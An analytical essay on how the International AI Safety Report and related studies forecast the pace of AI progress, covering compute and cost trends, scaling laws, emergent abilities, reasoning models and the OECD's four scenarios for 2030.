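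Since 2024, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5x a year, which is half the growth rate of the largest training runs and down from roughly 6x in 2023. The interim report anticipated that companies might keep scaling for a while by acquiring a large fraction of all the chips produced, and they still have room to do this. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and the top five developers together probably less than half. But a company with an eighth of the total can double its share only three times before it has all of it. Longer training runs also help to close the gap, but Epoch AI expects them to reach a practical maximum of about nine months around 2027.

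**Money** looked like the least pressing constraint. Large technology companies had enough cash to scale up the latest training runs by 100x to 1,000x. If those multiples refer to cost, which has grown 3.5x a year, the cash would last between three and a half and five and a half years, or until 2028 at the earliest.

By one measure, spending on single training runs has grown more slowly than that. Poleg's *The price of the frontier*, which uses Epoch's data up to July 2026, finds that the record cost has risen about tenfold since GPT-4 in 2023, or about 2x a year. The data may be missing the most recent and expensive runs. Epoch puts the cost of Grok 4 at $490 million.

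The final training run understates how much compute a frontier developer needs. At the three companies Epoch AI examined, OpenAI and the Chinese developers MiniMax and Z.ai, most research compute went to experiments and other research rather than final training runs. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Investors have so far paid for this, but the annual bills are now many times larger than the cost of any known training run.

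Chip makers and developers have not planned for a pause either. PC Gamer's *Jensen Huang says 100,000 Nvidia GPUs were used* (2026) reports that Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, expects 400,000 GPUs to come online for Astra's successor. Under the assumptions above, a 100-day run on all of them would use between 3 × 10^27 and 6 × 10^27 FLOP, exceeding even the higher version of the 2026 target.

### How the later editions changed the figures

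The 2025 Report replaced the range of 40x to 100x with a single figure of roughly 100x by the end of 2026, and added a projection of 10,000x by 2030. Reaching 100x between 2023 and the end of 2026 requires growth of 4.6x a year. Going from 100x to 10,000x over the next four years requires only 3.2x a year, so the longer projection already included a slowdown.

The 2026 Report projects a 125-fold increase by 2030. It counts from a later date than the 10,000x projection, after most of the first hundredfold increase had taken place, so the cut is smaller than it looks. Growth of 125x over the four to five years between the report's publication and the end of 2030 would be 2.6x to 3.3x a year, well below Epoch's current 5x and close to the growth in chip sales.

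The 2026 Report puts growth in algorithmic efficiency at 2x to 6x a year, up from 1.5x to 3x in the interim report. The new range includes most of the estimates described above, but not the 60x. It is also much wider. After three years, training would be 8 times more efficient at the low rate and 216 times more efficient at the high rate.

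## Why did its experts disagree about how fast progress would be?

The growth rates for compute, data and efficiency concern what developers put into a model, but the contributors to the interim report could not agree on how much more capable the resulting models would be. They wrote that experts "variously support the possibility" of capabilities advancing slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly. The executive summary states the extremes more strongly, saying that some experts think a slowdown is "by far most likely" and others think extremely rapid progress is "possible or likely".

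These positions overlap. Someone who gives a slowdown an 80% chance and extremely rapid progress a 5% chance can agree with both. AI was also improving so quickly in 2023 that progress could have slowed down and still been fast. The chapter doesn't define the three speeds, give probabilities for them or say how many experts held each view, and it cites no survey. Bengio and the other contributors acknowledge that there was no agreed method for predicting the pace of progress.

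The experts disagreed about how fast progress would be because they had different views of what rapid progress would require. Some thought that more compute and data, together with refinements of existing techniques, would be enough. Others thought it would take research breakthroughs, whose timing can't be planned.

### What scaling laws predict

The case for scaling rests partly on a formula. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained over 400 language models with between 70 million and 16 billion weights, and fitted this equation to the results:

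L(N, D) = E + A / N^α + B / D^β

L is the average prediction error, or loss, N is the number of weights, and D is the number of training tokens. E is the error that even a perfect model would make, because nobody can fully predict what a writer will put next. The second and third terms are the extra error from having a limited number of weights and training tokens, and they shrink as N and D grow, respectively.

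Training a model with N weights on D tokens takes roughly 6ND operations, so a developer with a fixed amount of compute has to choose between a larger model and more data. A 2020 scaling law implied that a developer with ten times the compute should use 5.5 times as many weights and 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues found that both should instead grow by the same factor, about 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with about the same compute as the earlier model Gopher, but with a quarter as many weights and over four times as much data.

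However, their published values for the formula were wrong. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed 240 of the training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a chart. They found that the fitting program had stopped too early, which Hoffmann's team confirmed. The original values implied about 70 tokens per weight, although Chinchilla used 20. The corrected values are E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43 and β = 0.3658, which imply about 20. With them, the formula gives the first two rows below. The third row is a hypothetical model with ten times Chinchilla's weights and data.

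| Model | Weights | Tokens | Error from limited size | Error from limited training | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 300 billion | 0.050 | 0.132 | 2.00 |
| Chinchilla | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.97 |
| 100x Chinchilla's compute | 700 billion | 14 trillion | 0.037 | 0.032 | 1.89 |

A loss of 2.00 means that the model typically gave the correct next token a probability of 13.5%. Chinchilla typically gave it 13.9%. The difference is small, but Chinchilla beat Gopher on a large range of tests, including MMLU, a broad exam-style benchmark, where it scored more than seven percentage points higher. No one could have predicted a gain of that size from the formula.

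Optimists can cite the third row because a hundred times more compute would remove over half of the error that training can remove. Sceptics can cite the same row because that increase would lower the loss by 0.088, and the next hundredfold increase would lower it by only 0.039.

The formula was also fitted to past experiments and may not hold for much larger models. *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that the formula's predictions get worse the further they go beyond the compute of the runs used to fit it. The formula also doesn't cover everything a developer cares about. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that some developers deliberately train small models on far more than 20 tokens per weight because small models are cheaper to run. A lower loss does not guarantee a successful product either. In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues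 mention that OpenAI discontinued GPT-4.5 even though its improvements were consistent with the scaling laws.

### Do new abilities appear suddenly?

The loss is an average over all kinds of text, so it can fall without showing which abilities have improved. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) calls an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't. Someone who extrapolated from the smaller models would miss it. The interim report gives the example of adding large numbers, which models above a certain size could do accurately when people prompted them to work step by step.

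Against this, Bengio cites Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo's *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), which found that some of these abilities grow gradually if researchers measure them differently. Suppose a test asks for a ten-digit answer and gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that gets each digit right with probability p, independently of the others, will score p^10. If p rises from 50% to 80% and then to 95%, the score goes from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The ability seems to appear suddenly on a chart of complete answers, even though the model's accuracy on single digits improved steadily.

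This helps forecasters, who can track the share of digits a model gets right. It matters less to someone who needs correct sums, because a model that gets half the digits right is useless to them. The finding is also consistent with Wei and colleagues' definition, which requires only that smaller models lack the ability, not that it appear suddenly in larger ones. Forecasters would still have to know in advance which ability to track and how much of it people need.

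In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues attribute the jump in the addition example to step-by-step prompting rather than to gradual improvement with size. If so, a better way of using a model can reveal an ability without new training. Scaling up can also make a model worse at some tasks, at least for a while. When researchers asked for a well-known phrase with a new ending, larger models were more likely to repeat the ending they had memorised.

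### Would scaling be enough?

The optimists in the interim report judged that scaling had already brought meaningful gains in understanding and reasoning. They thought that with much more compute and "perhaps moderate conceptual innovations", AI could reach a broadly human level or beyond on most cognitive tasks. Past progress was impressive. In 2019, GPT-2, then the most advanced language model, could not always count to ten. On the MATH benchmark, scores rose from about 5% in 2021 to 94.8% for OpenAI's o1 three years later, according to the 2025 Report. But although scaling removed many weaknesses, it may not remove the others, some of which may have survived because scaling has little effect on them.

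The chapter cites *Managing AI Risks in an Era of Rapid Progress* (2023) for this view. Its authors include Bengio, Mindermann and three of the interim report's senior advisers, Andrew Yao, Dawn Song and Ya-Qin Zhang. Bengio therefore had the final say on how to describe a dispute in which he had taken a side. This doesn't seem to have put the sceptics at a disadvantage, as their case takes up more of the text.

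Sceptics argued that deep learning, the training of neural networks with many layers, lacks parts of intelligence that more data and compute cannot supply. The chapter lists causal reasoning, abstraction from limited data, common sense, and flexible models of the world for predicting events. It cites the computer scientists Judea Pearl, Melanie Mitchell and Yann LeCun, none of whom contributed to the report.

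Some of the cited texts are older than the models in dispute. LeCun's address on the limits of deep learning dates from 2018, before GPT-2. *The Book of Why*, by Pearl and Dana Mackenzie, and Mitchell's *Why AI is harder than we think* (2021) both predate GPT-4. A larger model doesn't by itself refute an argument about what a training method can never teach, but these arguments were made before anyone could test them on the models of 2024. Mitchell and two co-authors tested GPT-4 on abstraction and reasoning in 2023, and the chapter also relies on their paper.

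Even if sceptics were right about the missing parts, progress would be slow only if the new ideas took a long time to arrive. The contributors argue that this could take many years, because major breakthroughs are rare and developers' existing infrastructure and habits could delay their use. They also call breakthroughs unpredictable, and if so, nobody could rule one out for the following year.

The contributors add that the two views are "not necessarily incompatible". The best models reasoned less well than most people, but each generation improved, and many researchers were trying to add slower, more deliberate reasoning and the ability to act autonomously. This reconciles the two sides more on the state of AI in 2024 than on its future, since it remained unclear whether scaling would be enough. The passage does identify the kind of work that later produced the next big advance.

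### Better use of models, and AI that does AI research

Developers could also make faster progress by improving models after pre-training. The interim report cites Davidson, Denain and colleagues' *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023), which measured each improvement by the increase in training compute that would raise benchmark performance as much. Many matched an increase of more than 5x, and some more than 20x. With training compute growing 4x a year, increases of 5x and 20x take 14 and 26 months.

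These methods are cheap, so developers with little money can use them. But each multiple applies to a particular benchmark. Two methods worth 5x each may also fix the same mistakes, and together they would then be worth much less than 25x. Bengio also warned that slower growth in training resources might slow the search for better methods.

AI research done by AI could matter more, and is the clearest route to extremely rapid progress, because each improvement in AI could speed up the next. In 2024, language models were already helping researchers write code, improve prompts and select training data. The interim report says little about the effect except that it would become harder to predict as models improved.

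How much AI speeds up research depends on how much of the work still needs people. If AI instantly does a share f of the work, measured by the time it takes people, and people do the rest at their old speed, research becomes 1 / (1 − f) times as fast. It is twice as fast when f is 50% and ten times as fast when f is 90%.

In a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from under 1% in February. With f = 26%, the formula gives a speed-up of 1.35x. The actual effect could be larger, because Claude also helps with work that people lead, or smaller, because supervision takes time and large experiments can run for weeks. Anthropic based the estimate on ratings by its own models, so the exact figure should be treated with some caution. The increase over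 six months is still large, and if the share kept growing, the remaining human work would soon be the main limit on further speed-up.

In the 2026 Report, Bengio and colleagues describe a pilot study in which forecasters estimated the chance that AI would soon make as much progress in two years as it had in the six years from 2018 to 2024. Experts in AI forecasting gave a median of 20%, and superforecasters, who are generalists with a strong record, gave 8%. The superforecasters' estimate rose to 18% when they assumed that AI could outperform human researchers on month-long projects. These estimates are much more precise than "extremely rapid", and they show that two groups can disagree by a factor of more than two while both consider the outcome unlikely.

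### What reasoning models changed

Reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and o3, soon added new evidence to the argument about scaling. OpenAI announced o3's test results just after the 2025 Report's cut-off for evidence, so Bengio added a chair's note. He wrote that o3 had made a breakthrough on a test of abstract reasoning that he and many other experts had until recently thought was beyond AI. Sceptics had listed abstraction among the abilities AI lacked. Bengio took the results as evidence that progress might stay fast or even accelerate, but noted that there was no public information on o3's real-world performance.

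The trend continued in 2025. *International AI Safety Report 2025* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2025), a short update published that October, attributed the latest advances mainly to reasoning training and greater inference compute rather than to larger models. The best models answered about 26% of the questions in Humanity's Last Exam, which covers over 100 expert subjects, compared with less than 5% for models from early 2024. The length of software and reasoning tasks that AI could complete with a 50% success rate rose from 18 minutes to over two hours in a year. That is a doubling every four to five months, compared with about every seven months over the longer term, though a rate calculated from two points is not very reliable.

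Optimists can count reasoning models as more scaling, because the models are still neural networks, mostly Transformers, and they improve with more training compute and more inference compute. Bengio calls using more inference compute "inference scaling". The interim report had also already described precursors of the methods, such as step-by-step prompting and training with rewards.

Sceptics can reply that a new idea was necessary. These results depended on the newer kind of fine-tuning, which rewards correct answers. Larger models trained only to predict text had not produced them, and no formula based on weights and tokens had predicted them.

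The optimists have the stronger case. They had allowed for moderate innovations, while the sceptics in the interim report expected that major ones beyond deep learning would be needed. But the sceptics were right that larger pre-training runs would not account for all of the progress. Either way, the advance arrived within months, which counts against the forecast of a long wait.

Numerical forecasts are easier to test. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of them. Superforecasters and the public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had underestimated it by less, and company leaders had slightly overestimated it. Todd himself had forecast that models would score 32% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, but they reached 94% by September.

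This supports the people who expected rapid progress, but not the most extreme forecasts. It cannot show which of the interim report's experts were right, because they gave no numerical forecasts to check. Eighteen months is also a short period. Superforecasters had also underestimated benchmark scores and company revenue, but these are only part of what people mean by progress.

### Four scenarios for 2030

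The later editions kept the range of possibilities wide. The 2025 Report still said that capabilities could advance slowly, rapidly or extremely rapidly, but it now stated that the available evidence, as well as expert opinion, supported each possibility. The 2026 Report found "little expert consensus" and presented four scenarios for AI in 2030 from the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries. Each scenario compares AI's progress with that of an older technology.

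| Progress | AI in 2030 | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Stalls | Quickly does tasks that take people hours, but is unreliable and needs much human support | Passenger aircraft speed, which levelled off after 1960 |
| Slows | A useful assistant that can use a computer and correct some of its own errors | Antibiotic discovery, which slowed after the 1960s |
| Continues | An expert collaborator that completes many month-long professional tasks on a computer | Computer chips, whose power doubled about every two years for five decades |
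| Accelerates | A remote worker that matches or surpasses people at cognitive tasks | DNA sequencing, which improved faster than exponentially from 2000 to 2020 |

These descriptions give much of the detail that the word "slowly" left out in 2024, and someone could check in 2030 which one fits best. The OECD considers all four scenarios plausible but doesn't assign them probabilities, so they still don't show how expert opinion is split among them.

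The first scenario, in which progress runs into fundamental limits after 2025, looks doubtful. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in 2025, scored about 25% on FrontierMath, and models reached 94% in 2026. A stall could still begin later, for example if investors cut spending.

Sceptics also have arguments that don't depend on a stall. Reasoning training works best when a program can check the answers, and in February 2026 experts still disagreed about whether the gains would extend beyond mathematics and programming. The software tasks used to measure progress leave out much of what makes real projects difficult, such as incomplete information and coordination with other people. In one study cited in the 2026 Report, AI tools slowed experienced programmers by 19% on complex tasks, though the programmers believed the tools had made them faster.

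Some experts also took test results as signs that the models' reasoning was sophisticated pattern-matching. In the October 2025 update, Bengio and colleagues describe a study in which reasoning models failed on problems above a certain complexity, even with enough compute to solve them. In another study, performance fell by up to 65% when researchers reworded the questions.

That explanation is harder to defend after October 2026, when OpenAI's models proved the local smoothing conjecture, a problem in analysis open since 1991. This result does less to answer the sceptics' doubts about messy, open-ended work, because a proof checker can verify a theorem, but no comparable program can check whether a business plan or a medical research project is good.
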